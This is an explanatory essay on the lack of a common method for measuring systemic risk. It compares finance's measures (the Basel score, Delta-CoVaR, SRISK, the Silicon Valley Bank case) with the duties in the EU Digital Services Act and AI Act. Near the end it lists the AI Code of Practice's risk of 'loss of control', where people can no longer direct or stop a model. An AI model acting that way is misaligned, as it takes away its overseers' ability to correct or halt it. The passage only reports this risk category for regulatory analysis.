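# Why there is no common method for measuring systemic risk in the technology sector

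## What systemic risk means and what measuring it requires

Systemic risk is the risk that harm in one part of a system spreads through the whole system or disables it. The term comes from the study of banking crises and now appears in two European Union laws on technology. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, puts a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Neither law contains a method for measuring systemic risk.

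The two laws give fairly little guidance on measurement. Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to take account of the "severity and probability" of each risk. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, give examples of what a company could consider: whether an effect can reach many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These examples all concern severity and do not help companies estimate probability. The recitals provide for an official methodology for counting users, but for the risks themselves they refer to the companies' own methodologies. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not list any.

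TikTok, Amazon and Meta were among the companies that published their first DSA assessments in late 2024. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the European Commission and national regulators spent the following year examining them closely. The AI Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the best-known AI developers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Commission supervises systemic-risk duties under both laws, using its AI Office to supervise those for AI models. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) points out that, subject to that supervision, both laws let the companies themselves decide which of the risks they find need reducing and how.

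### How one bank's failure becomes everyone's

A bank lends out most of the money that its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. If depositors start to doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the withdrawals can bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived. The problem becomes systemic when it spreads to other banks, and Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, describe two ways this can happen.

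Failure can spread through debts between banks. Bank A fails to repay Bank B, and the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), so B fails to repay Bank C, and so on. A bank with enough capital to absorb the loss stops the chain. Failure can also spread between banks that owe each other nothing. Depositors at other banks see that Bank A has failed and wonder whether their own bank made the same kind of loans. They cannot find out quickly, so they move their money before investigating. For a while, sound banks lose funds along with unsound ones. Kaufman and Scott call this a "common shock". They also record a looser usage, in which "systemic" refers to any disruption large enough to affect most of the economy at once, however it spreads.

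Their own definition is the one later writers quote most: "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as distinct from breakdowns in its parts, as shown by most or all of the parts moving together. Writing five years before the 2008 crisis, they doubted that the danger was as common as bankers feared, and found little evidence that one American bank's insolvency had often caused solvent banks to fail.

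After the crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk for the board as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A 2019 amendment made clear that damage to the economy of a single member state is enough.

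These definitions do not always cover the same events. Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk by a pattern inside the system, while the EU defines it by damage outside the system. If forty small banks fail together and their customers all find other lenders within a week, Kaufman and Scott's definition arguably applies but the EU's does not. If one payment network stops for a month and no other institution fails, the EU's definition arguably applies but Kaufman and Scott's does not.

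Finance has not settled on a definition of systemic risk either. The Atlanta Fed, in *Notes from the Vault*, rated Kaufman and Scott's definition as probably the best in print but objected that its term "breakdown" is vague, leaving it unclear whether the run on Northern Rock, a single British bank, was a sign that the financial system risked breaking down. Hendricks (2009), in *Defining Systemic Risk*, instead proposed a shift from one stable state to a much worse one, which feedback then makes hard to reverse. Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, argued that anyone who wants to limit government bailouts needs a definition clear enough to measure, because otherwise there is no boundary between the firms that qualify for rescue and those that don't.

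### A systemic harm and a large sum of harms

Imagine a town of 20,000 people below a dam. One winter, a hard frost bursts the pipes in 5,000 homes. Another winter, the dam fails and floods the same 5,000 homes. The number of flooded homes is the same both times, but after the frost the plumbers, the hospital and the roads still work, and neighbours with dry houses can take people in. The dam water also sweeps away the bridge and the electricity substation, so each household's loss makes the next household's loss worse, and help has to come from outside.

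*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes among its four criteria for systemic risk a collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms. The other three are the scale of the damage, its possible irreversibility, and the complexity that lets it cascade. One of the paper's examples is a leading language model with biased outputs that many firms have built into hiring, lending and content moderation. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can try another if employers judge independently, but if they all rely on the same model, the next employer is likely to make the same mistake. A count of wrong rejections would not include this loss of alternatives.

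Size alone therefore doesn't make a harm systemic, though large harms are often systemic too and assessors can easily confuse the two. A platform with 100 million users may host a very large number of frauds, each of which hurts one buyer. Whether these frauds pose a systemic risk depends on more than their number, for instance on whether buyers stop trusting online trade altogether.

### From banks to platforms and AI models

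Hacker and colleagues trace the term's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, after which EU law began to address the risk that a failed payment at one bank would spread to others. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, cites a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that applied the term more widely, to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. But the 2008 crisis made the term prominent in law, and the regulation founding the Board followed in 2010.

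The DSA applied the concept of systemic risk to platforms in 2022. It does not define the term but lists kinds of systemic risk, including illegal content and harm to elections. The AI Act of 2024 does define it, and ties the definition to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to Carey, legislators added the concept late in the drafting, after ChatGPT forced them to deal with models that had no single intended use. He thinks the term in the AI Act mainly stands in for uncertainty about what such models will do.

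In banking, Carey argues, systemic risk refers to failures that arise within a network of institutions and spread through it. In the AI Act, the term also covers the effects of a model's interaction with society, so the "system" at risk may be an election, a health service or public trust. Hacker and colleagues report that critics of the DSA are similarly unsure whether the system is the platform, its recommendation software, its advertising technology or the wider digital environment. Palumbo considers the two laws closer than their wording suggests, since both address large-scale effects on much the same public interests. But he accepts that neither specifies how to assess a risk to a value such as civic discourse, or how to tell when it has become systemic.

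Hacker and colleagues also write that the notion was "well defined" in finance, a claim that Kaufman and Scott and the Atlanta Fed would not accept. Finance did have two practical advantages. Its system consists of institutions that a regulator can list, and their debts to one another are in euros or dollars. The 2010 regulation also gives a public body, the Board, the task of developing a common set of indicators to identify and measure systemic risk. For platforms, *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* describes the assessment of content moderation as "unknown territory for industry, academics, and regulators alike".

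### Hazard, capability, exposure, probability and severity

Much of the confusion over measurement comes from treating five different quantities as one. The dam keeps them apart fairly well.

- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm: the water behind the wall.
- **Capability** is what that source could do if nothing held it back: how deep and how fast the flood would run when it reached the first houses.
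- **Exposure** is who and what stands in the way: the people, homes and substation on the valley floor.
- **Probability** is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, such as the chance that the wall fails this year.
- **Severity** is how bad the result would be if it did happen: the number of deaths, the cost, the years of rebuilding.

Each can change while others stay the same. If the town builds a new suburb by the river, exposure rises but the wall's strength doesn't change. If engineers replace the wall with a taller and better one, the flood it could release grows, while the chance of a release may fall. Nobody can work out whether the wall will hold from the volume of the lake alone. Severity depends on both capability and exposure, and on other factors such as whether the town has sirens.

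The same gaps exist in technology. A company might run a capability evaluation to test whether its model can find flaws in the software that runs a water utility. Exposure depends on how many utilities run the software. The probability of harm depends on whether someone who wants to attack a utility gets access to the model, tries, and gets past the defences. The DSA's threshold for a very large platform, 45 million average monthly users in the EU, measures exposure, not how dangerous the service is. The dam example is too simple in one respect because, unlike water, people who misuse a model or a platform look for the weakest point and adapt when the company adds safeguards.

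Even someone who knows the probability and the severity has a choice to make about how to combine them. Suppose the wall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year and a failure would kill 2,000 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2{,}000 = 0.2 \text{ deaths per year.}$$

A dangerous bend in the road that kills one person every five years can have the same expected loss as a rare disaster that would kill much of a town, but few people would call the bend a threat to the town as a whole. An average can hide what makes a risk systemic, so a method has to specify whether it reports the average loss, the chance of a catastrophe, or both.

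### The five parts of a common methodology

A common method exists when two competent assessors of the same case can be expected to reach similar results, and later events can show whether those results were right. This requires the assessors to share five things.

| Part | What it settles | For the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which harm, to which system, over what period | Deaths in the town from a failure of the wall within one year |
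| Unit | What the result counts | Expected deaths, or the chance of more than 1,000 deaths |
| Data | Which observations every assessor uses | Inspection records, water levels, a census of the valley |
| Procedure | The steps from the data to the result | A flood model with fixed assumptions about warning time |
| Check | How outcomes can prove the result wrong | The failure records of many similar dams |

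Banking offers a real example that comes close. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. Kaufman and Scott recount how staff of the House Banking Committee worked out what would have happened without government protection. The object was the insolvency of other banks through losses on Continental, and the unit was the number of banks. The data were each bank's exposure and its reported capital. The procedure was to assume a loss rate and count the banks whose losses exceeded their capital. The staff found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if they had lost sixty cents on every dollar, more than ten times the actual rate, and that none would have at ten cents. These estimates could not be checked against real insolvencies, because the federal deposit insurer protected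 all of Continental's creditors and no other bank lost anything.

A measure is *reliable* if different assessors who apply it to the same case agree, and *valid* if the result tracks the risk it is supposed to measure. The Continental exercise was very reliable, because anyone with the same books and the same assumed loss rate would arrive at the same 27. Its validity is more doubtful; it covers only losses that spread through debts and leaves out depositors who panic because their own bank resembles the failed one. Kaufman and Scott judged that this kind of panic is more common than contagion through debts, particularly in the short run.

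The height of the dam's wall is a reliable measure, since two surveyors will agree on it to the centimetre, but it is almost no help in estimating the chance of failure. Estimates of that chance can have the opposite fault. Ten experienced engineers might give estimates that are about right on average but differ a hundredfold from one another, and a regulator who hears from only one of them cannot know whether that estimate is close to the average or far from it.

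Reliability is much easier to establish than validity because it requires only a second assessor. Establishing validity requires observed outcomes, which are scarce for rare events. Fifty years without a failure is weak evidence for the estimate of 1 in 10,000, because a dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year would also get through fifty years about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). To tell the two apart, engineers need many dams. If owners replace each dam that fails, a thousand similar dams watched for fifty years should produce about five failures at the lower rate and about 500 at the higher. There are not thousands of very large platforms or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and their makers keep changing them.

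Most people who study the DSA want more uniformity. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) recommends consistent and reliable metrics, and Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society groups, want a more consistent framework so that outsiders can compare companies' assessments. But Liberties and EPD also acknowledge that the lack of guidelines in the first round may have revealed problems that assessors would have missed with a rigid format. Fixing a method early risks missing such problems. Assessors who all fill in the same form will agree more, but that may be partly because none of them has looked at what the form leaves out.

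## How finance measures systemic risk and where its measures disagree

After the 2008 crisis, bank supervisors wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital than others, so they needed a list of such banks that many governments would accept. Supervisors can order a bank to report what it owns and owes. Economists outside the authorities rarely have all of those reports, so many of them turned to share prices, which are public and change every day. Benoit, Colliard and colleagues (2015), in *Where the Risks Lie*, found that studies using confidential data tend to examine one source of systemic risk at a time, while measures built on market data give an overall figure but are not directly linked to any particular theory of how crises happen.

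*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) notes that a survey by Bisias and colleagues covered 31 measures. The official Basel score and two measures based on share prices, Delta-CoVaR and SRISK, are enough to show how such measures work and why they disagree.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, sets out the official method in *Global systemically important banks*. Every year it applies the method to a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. The method divides systemic importance into five equally weighted categories. A bank's score for size is its share of the sample's total, and its score in each of the other categories is its average share across several indicators.

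| Category (20% each) | What the indicators count | Share of the sample total, example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | 2% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, securities issued | 4% |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | 2% |
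| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale | 3% |

The example bank's score is the average of the five shares, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 3}{5} = 2.8\% = 280 \text{ basis points.}$$

The Basel Committee counts any bank that scores 130 or more as globally important and sorts these banks into "buckets" 100 points wide. The example bank's score of 280 puts it in the second bucket, which runs from 230 to 329. The committee requires banks in this bucket to hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of their risk-weighted assets (assets counted at more or less than full value, depending on their risk). If the example bank has risk-weighted assets of €800 billion, it needs another €12 billion of capital. The surcharge is 1% in the lowest bucket and 3.5% in the highest.

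The Basel score measures only the damage that a bank's failure would do, which in the terms used for the dam means exposure and severity. The committee deliberately left out the probability of failure, so a reckless bank and a careful one with the same totals get the same score.

Each score is a share of a total, so the scores also cannot show whether the whole system has become more dangerous. The sample's total exposures grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank whose exposures grew at the same rate would have kept the same score for size.

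The equal weights are a convention, and changing them can change the result. If interconnectedness counted for 60% and each of the other categories for 10%, the example bank would score 340 and face a surcharge of 2%. In 2013 the committee found that the substitutability category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody (holding securities on behalf of clients), and decided to cap that category at 500 points. For a bank with 12% of the category, the cap reduces the category's contribution to the final score from 240 points to 100.

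In *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2017), Hurlin, Benoit and Perignon used regulatory data on 119 banks to look for bias in the scores, and concluded that it favors custodian banks. They also found that exchange rates affect the scores. The method converts all amounts to euros, so when the euro weakens, an American bank's dollar business looks larger and a eurozone bank's share of the total shrinks, even if neither bank has changed.

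Supervisors can override the formula, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so rarely and only with documented evidence. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the requirement for one of its own banks than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, then settles the list with national authorities. The 2025 list had the same 29 banks as the 2024 list, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*, although Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down.

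The committee publishes the sample totals, the thresholds and the banks' indicators, so outsiders can reproduce the formula's results in a spreadsheet. The score is therefore about as reliable as a measure can be, but it may not be a valid measure of systemic risk.

### Delta-CoVaR

Delta-CoVaR starts from value at risk, or VaR, a standard figure in banking. A bank's weekly VaR at the 95% level is the loss that it exceeds only in the worst 5% of weeks. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, extended the idea to the financial system as a whole. They estimate the system's VaR with a particular bank in distress, estimate it again with the same bank in its median state, and take the difference:

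$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}_i = \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ in distress}) - \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ in its median state}).$$

"Distress" here means that the bank's loss equals its own VaR. Economists can't put a bank into distress as an experiment, so they collect years of share-price returns for the bank and for an index of financial firms, and fit a quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through the average of the system's losses, whereas this one fits a line that 95% of those losses stay below. The slope is the number of percentage points by which the system's bad-week loss grows for each extra percentage point that the bank loses. Multiplying the slope by the gap between the bank's VaR and its median loss gives Delta-CoVaR.

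Suppose Bank A has a VaR of 10%, a median loss of zero and a slope of 0.4. Its Delta-CoVaR is 4 percentage points. Bank B also has a median loss of zero and is riskier on its own, with a VaR of 15%, but its slope is only 0.2, so its Delta-CoVaR is 3 points. Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's blog, plotted both measures for real financial firms at the end of 2006 and found only a weak link between a firm's risk in isolation and its contribution to systemic risk. A regulator who looked at banks one by one would therefore have misjudged how much some of them contributed to systemic risk.

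The word "contribution" claims more than the calculation can support, however. If Bank A and the rest of the system fall together because they all hold the same bad mortgages, Bank A gets a high Delta-CoVaR without having passed any losses on. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, concede that it is "a tall order" to separate contagion from shared risks in this kind of data. (Brunnermeier is one of the inventors of Delta-CoVaR.)

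The measure also depends on very few observations. Ten years of data contain about 520 weeks, so the worst 5% are 26 weeks and the worst 1% only five. Liberty Street Economics warned that after a run of good years risk "seems tamed", and that the estimate may then rise sharply when a new shock arrives. To address this, Adrian and Brunnermeier built a forward-looking version from features such as a bank's size, its borrowing and its reliance on short-term funding. By their estimate, the value for the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the Delta-CoVaR that the crisis later produced, which still leaves much of it unpredicted. They calculated this after the crisis, using data from before it.

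### SRISK

SRISK works in the opposite direction. It starts with a crash in the whole market and estimates how much capital a given bank would then be short of. Brownlees and Engle developed it, as did Acharya, Engle and Richardson in a related paper. The formula is

$$\text{SRISK} = k \cdot D - (1-k)(1-\text{LRMES}) \cdot E,$$

where *D* is the bank's debt, *E* is the market value of its shares, and *k* is the capital it ought to have as a fraction of its assets, usually 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of their value that the bank's shares would be expected to lose if the market fell by 40% within six months.

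For example, a bank might have debts of 900 and shares worth 100. If LRMES is 50%, the crash leaves it with equity of 50 and assets of 950. It needs equity of 76, which is 8% of its assets, so it is 26 short. If LRMES is 30%, the crash leaves equity of 70 and assets of 970. The bank then needs 77.6 and is only 7.6 short. If LRMES is below about 22%, there is no shortfall.

The debt and the share price are easy to look up, so most of the uncertainty is in LRMES, which describes how shares would behave in a rare kind of crash. Acharya and colleagues list 21 episodes of financial stress in the United States between 1895 and 2023. The main share index lost more than 40% from start to finish in only four of them, each of which lasted more than a year.

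Economists therefore work from ordinary bad days. They estimate the bank's average loss on days when the market falls by more than 2%, a figure they call the marginal expected shortfall or MES, and scale it up. One version that Benoit and colleagues describe comes to

$$\text{LRMES} \approx 1 - e^{-18 \times \text{MES}},$$

with MES written as a positive loss. A bank that loses 2% on such days gets an LRMES of about 30%, and one that loses 3.9% gets about 50%. For the example bank, then, a difference of less than two percentage points on a bad day more than triples the estimated shortfall in a crash.

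### How often the measures pick the same banks

Benoit and colleagues compared three market-based measures: MES, SRISK and Delta-CoVaR. They calculated each one for 94 large American financial firms on every trading day from 2000 to 2010, and listed the ten firms it ranked as riskiest each day. On 1,263 of the 2,767 days (46%), no firm appeared in all three top tens. The average overlap was 9.9% between SRISK and Delta-CoVaR, 18.9% between MES and SRISK, and 43% between MES and Delta-CoVaR.

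On the last day of the sample, 31 December 2010, the SRISK list included Bank of America, Citigroup and JP Morgan. The Delta-CoVaR list shared no firms with it and included H&R Block, best known for preparing tax returns. Even with twenty firms on each list, only three appeared on every measure's list.

The measures disagree because they respond to different features of a firm, not because of random noise. Each measure ranked firms in nearly the same order from one day to the next, with rank correlations between 91% and 98%. In the later part of the sample, beta, which is how strongly a firm's shares move with the market, explained 95% of the variation in MES between firms. For SRISK, total debts explained 83%. Delta-CoVaR bore little relation to VaR across firms, but for any single firm it rose and fell in proportion to the firm's own VaR. A bank could therefore improve its Delta-CoVaR over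 time by reducing the extreme swings in its own shares, whatever it did to its ties with other banks.

The measures also estimate different things. MES and SRISK estimate how badly a bank would fare if the financial system were in trouble, while Delta-CoVaR estimates how badly the system would fare if the bank were in trouble. Both are worth knowing, but there is no reason to expect them to rank banks in the same order.

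The overlap between MES and SRISK rose to 60% in October 2008, at the height of the crisis, but by then most people could already tell which banks were in trouble without such measures.

Benoit and colleagues argue that nobody can check which of the disagreeing measures is right, because nobody can observe, even afterwards, how much a given firm contributed to the risk of the system. Comparing the measures with the official list of important banks would not help, since that assumes the list is correct. Of the five parts of a common method, finance has an object, a unit, data and a procedure for each measure, but lacks the check.

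### Testing the measures against past crises

The newest large test avoids the problem by comparing firms' scores with how the firms later fared. Acharya and colleagues calculated the measures for thousands of American financial firms shortly before each of 21 stress episodes, from a stock market crash in 1902–03 to the bank failures of 2023. Firms with worse scores generally had more volatile share prices and larger losses during the episode, and banks with worse scores tended to lend less and earn less.

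The measures were much better at ranking firms within a crisis than at predicting how bad the crisis would be. The economists connect the weaker predictions with the tendency of such measures to be low just before a crisis, when markets are calm. The measures were also more informative in severe crises than in mild ones. In the milder crises, Delta-CoVaR had no statistically significant link to how volatile a firm's shares became.

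They also tested whether the measures could predict bank failures, using data on 1,131 listed banks and 51 failures between 1959 and 2023. They judged each measure by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a bank about to fail has a worse score than one that is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. One year ahead, SRISK divided by the bank's market value reached 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a set of accounting figures such as profitability, funding and growth. Three and five years ahead, the accounting figures did better than any of the market measures, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.77. Combining accounting and market data gave the best results at every horizon.

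These are good results, though two of the three economists helped invent the measures, and independent replication would be welcome. A larger problem is that they tested the measures against the misfortunes of individual firms. A measure can be excellent at finding banks that are about to fail but no good at finding banks whose failure would bring down others. The study is strong evidence that the measures contain useful information about fragility, but it does little to answer the objection of Benoit and colleagues about contribution.

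Pastorino and Uberti (2023), in *An empirical comparison of correlation-based systemic risk measures*, wanted to score measures by whether they correctly classified crises. They found no widely accepted definition of a systemic crisis, so they had to choose one subjectively first.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, with $208 billion in assets, when it failed in March 2023 (Rosengren and Comati, 2026). Its depositors had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, according to the American Action Forum's *The Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*. Runs followed at Signature Bank and First Republic, and regional bank shares fell sharply. On 12 March the American authorities announced a "systemic risk exception" to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Quartz noted at the time that neither bank was on the global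 list of systemically important banks.

Silicon Valley Bank would not have come close to the Basel score's threshold of 130 basis points. The sample's total exposures were about €103 trillion at the end of 2022. Even if we count a dollar as a euro and treat the bank's assets as its total exposures, its share was 0.2%, or 20 basis points. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to average nearly 160 points across the other four categories, which is hardly plausible for a bank of its size.

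The Basel committee designed its score to find banks whose failure would damage the global economy, and a regional American lender may not belong on that list. But the score also misses one way that trouble spreads. Its interconnectedness category counts debts and claims between financial firms, plus the securities that a bank has issued. No category measures how similar one bank looks to another in depositors' view. In March 2023 depositors ran from other banks soon after the first failure, much as in the "common shock" that Kaufman and Scott described twenty years earlier.

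Measures based on share prices have a different weakness, since they reflect a loss only after investors recognize it. Money and Banking's *The Extraordinary Failures Exposed by Silicon Valley Bank's Collapse* describes a "massive erosion" of the bank's capital during 2022 and calls the episode a failure of market discipline. If investors underestimate such losses, the value of *E* in the SRISK formula is too high and the estimated shortfall too low. The wider episode was also very mild by the standard that Acharya and colleagues use, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, which rose by 0.15 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points in the crisis of 2007–08. On their evidence, Delta-CoVaR is least informative in such mild episodes.

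The American Action Forum blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on a highly concentrated customer base and heavy investment in long-term government bonds. The Basel score, Delta-CoVaR and SRISK have no direct input for how concentrated a bank's depositors are. Supervisors had access to far more information than these measures use, but they still did not prevent the failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank's contingency plan for a shortage of cash had weaknesses that were known in November 2021, and the bank had only partly fixed them when it failed. The review also found that supervisors missed some key issues entirely. The bank was not unusually secretive, since its parent company had published systemic-risk indicators, which Donohue, Feierstein and Crane's *The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank* later compared with those of similar banks.

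People still disagree about whether Silicon Valley Bank's failure was systemic. The American Action Forum thought it reflected the bank's own errors more than problems in the banking industry, and feared that rescuing all the depositors would set a disastrous precedent. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* takes the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as proof that banks too small to face the strictest scrutiny can endanger the system. Because the authorities stepped in within days, nobody can know how far the runs would have spread or whether the rescue was necessary. The same was true of Continental Illinois in 1984.

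### What finance has that technology lacks

Finance's measures disagree even though it has much better data than technology regulators have. Banks publish balance sheets, so an assessor can add up what they own and owe in a single currency. The largest banks must also report the 13 Basel indicators to supervisors in a fixed format, and any bank with exposures above €200 billion must disclose them publicly. Technology regulators have counts of users, but no equivalent set of figures for the risks.

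Benoit and colleagues could compare their measures on 2,767 days because each firm had a share price every day it traded. A bank's share price contains information about its risk of failure because its shareholders stand to lose their money. A platform's shareholders may lose nothing if its service damages an election, so even a perfectly informed market might not react. Technology companies also have daily share prices, but these would be a poor measure of harm to anyone other than investors.

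Finance also has a long record of crises, which let Acharya and colleagues test their measures on 21 stress episodes and 51 bank failures. INSEAD Knowledge notes that AI has no comparable history and warns that copying finance's "riskometers" could cause regulators to overlook important sources of risk. Financial regulators also have more explicit legal mandates, a contrast that Hacker and colleagues attribute to Palumbo.

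Economists still have not found one measure that they all accept. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016), one of the economists behind *Where the Risks Lie* said that no method could yet capture all the risk in a system, a conclusion he called "rather sad, but useful". He partly blamed data that researchers could not get. If such a method existed, he suggested, regulators could perhaps simply tax each bank according to its contribution to the overall risk.

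The Basel Committee's members agreed on a method for scoring banks without having to agree that a score of 280, for example, is the true amount of risk that a bank poses to the world. They agreed on what banks must report, how to add up the figures, what cutoff score to use and who may overrule the result, and they review the method every three years. The Committee chose its indicators partly because they are relatively simple, and considered them more robust than the available models or a handful of market figures.

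## What technology laws ask to be measured

The Basel Committee's members were all scoring the damage that a large bank's failure would do, but technology laws cover several different kinds of harm. The DSA covers harm that very large platforms and search engines may do across the EU, and the AI Act covers dangers that come with the most advanced AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. A method that works well for one of these laws may not work for another.

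### The DSA's list of four risk groups

The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. CMPF, a European research centre on media freedom, reports that people generally take the term to mean risks that affect society at large, which gives an assessor little to count. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risk that every assessment has to include:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
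- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and the right not to suffer discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, on minors and on people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

Palumbo points out that the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks is open, so a company may have to assess other risks it finds. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the listed topics broad and ambiguous. It also reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks, although none of the four groups of risks on the list mentions disinformation by name.

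The groups of risks in Article 34 have no common unit of measurement. An assessor can try to measure the risk from illegal content by counting posts and views, because the spread itself is the risk. For elections, the assessor has to estimate an effect outside the service that nobody can observe, such as how people would have voted if they had not seen certain posts. If a platform halves the views of illegal posts but its teenage users start sleeping an hour less, Article 34 provides no way to work out whether the platform's systemic risk has gone up or down.

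The article also requires companies to make each assessment "specific to their services", according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Article 34*. A company therefore has to examine the design and use of its own platform, but it does not have to add up the effects of its platform and its competitors'.

### The AI Act's three conditions

The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues break the definition into three conditions, all of which a risk has to meet:

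- It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the "Union market", meaning the EU's internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
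- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

A separate article determines which models carry the extra duties. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Carey notes that a provider whose model passes this threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model's specific characteristics justify an exception. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities cannot be enough by themselves, because a model could be among the most advanced and still pose no systemic risk if its safeguards were nearly perfect. On their reading, an assessor has to look at both what the model can do and what its safeguards prevent.

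Palumbo, who considers the AI Act and the DSA close in practice, notes that the AI Act's list of protected interests looks exhaustive but includes "society as a whole", which is so vague that almost any large harm could fit. This argument is convincing about which interests the laws protect. But the AI Act also requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, and the DSA has no similar condition.

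### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read the word "specific", each of which requires an assessor to measure a different set of harms.

On the *category* reading, a kind of risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. Older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, so this reading would exclude many of the risks that worried legislators most.

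On the *level* reading, a risk counts if its level (its probability combined with its severity) is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. For example, help with biological weapons would count if the newest models increased attackers' ability to cause harm much more than older models do.

On the *presence* reading, a risk counts if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Writing text and generating images are such capabilities, so the false statements and discrimination that can result from them would count.

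Suppose an assessor could put different harms on a single scale, and that help with biological weapons scored 1 for older models and 10 for the newest, while biased decisions about people scored 50 for both. On the category reading, neither risk is systemic. On the level reading, only help with weapons is systemic, although bias scores five times as high for the newest models. On the presence reading, both risks are systemic.

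Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the level reading is correct under current law. The AI Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as one. The AI Office's guidelines also treat these capabilities as unique to the most advanced models.

If they are right, an assessor has to measure the difference between the newest models and older ones. This requires scores for both, obtained in the same way, and a rule for how large a gap is "significant". The definition does not include such a rule.

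Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are a good test case. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. If every false statement did the same harm, the more advanced model would pose less risk, and the level reading would exclude hallucinations. But a more advanced model's errors may be more convincing. Each would have to do about 38% more harm (40/29 ≈ 1.38) just to match the older model's total, and more than that to make the risk "significantly" higher. Hacker and colleagues call this "a narrow road" to recognising hallucinations as a systemic risk.

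Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental damage meets the condition more easily because the most advanced models tend to use the most energy and water. This argument seems strained, because energy use depends on a model's size and the amount of computing it needs, and two models with the same capabilities could differ greatly in both.

### The Code of Practice and fundamental rights

Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Appendix 1.4 of the code turns the definition of systemic risk into a list of four "specified systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

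Fundamental rights do not have their own entry. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the Code's negotiation over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers to society or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. These harms may be more likely to happen now and to affect many vulnerable people, but their costs are harder for providers to calculate.

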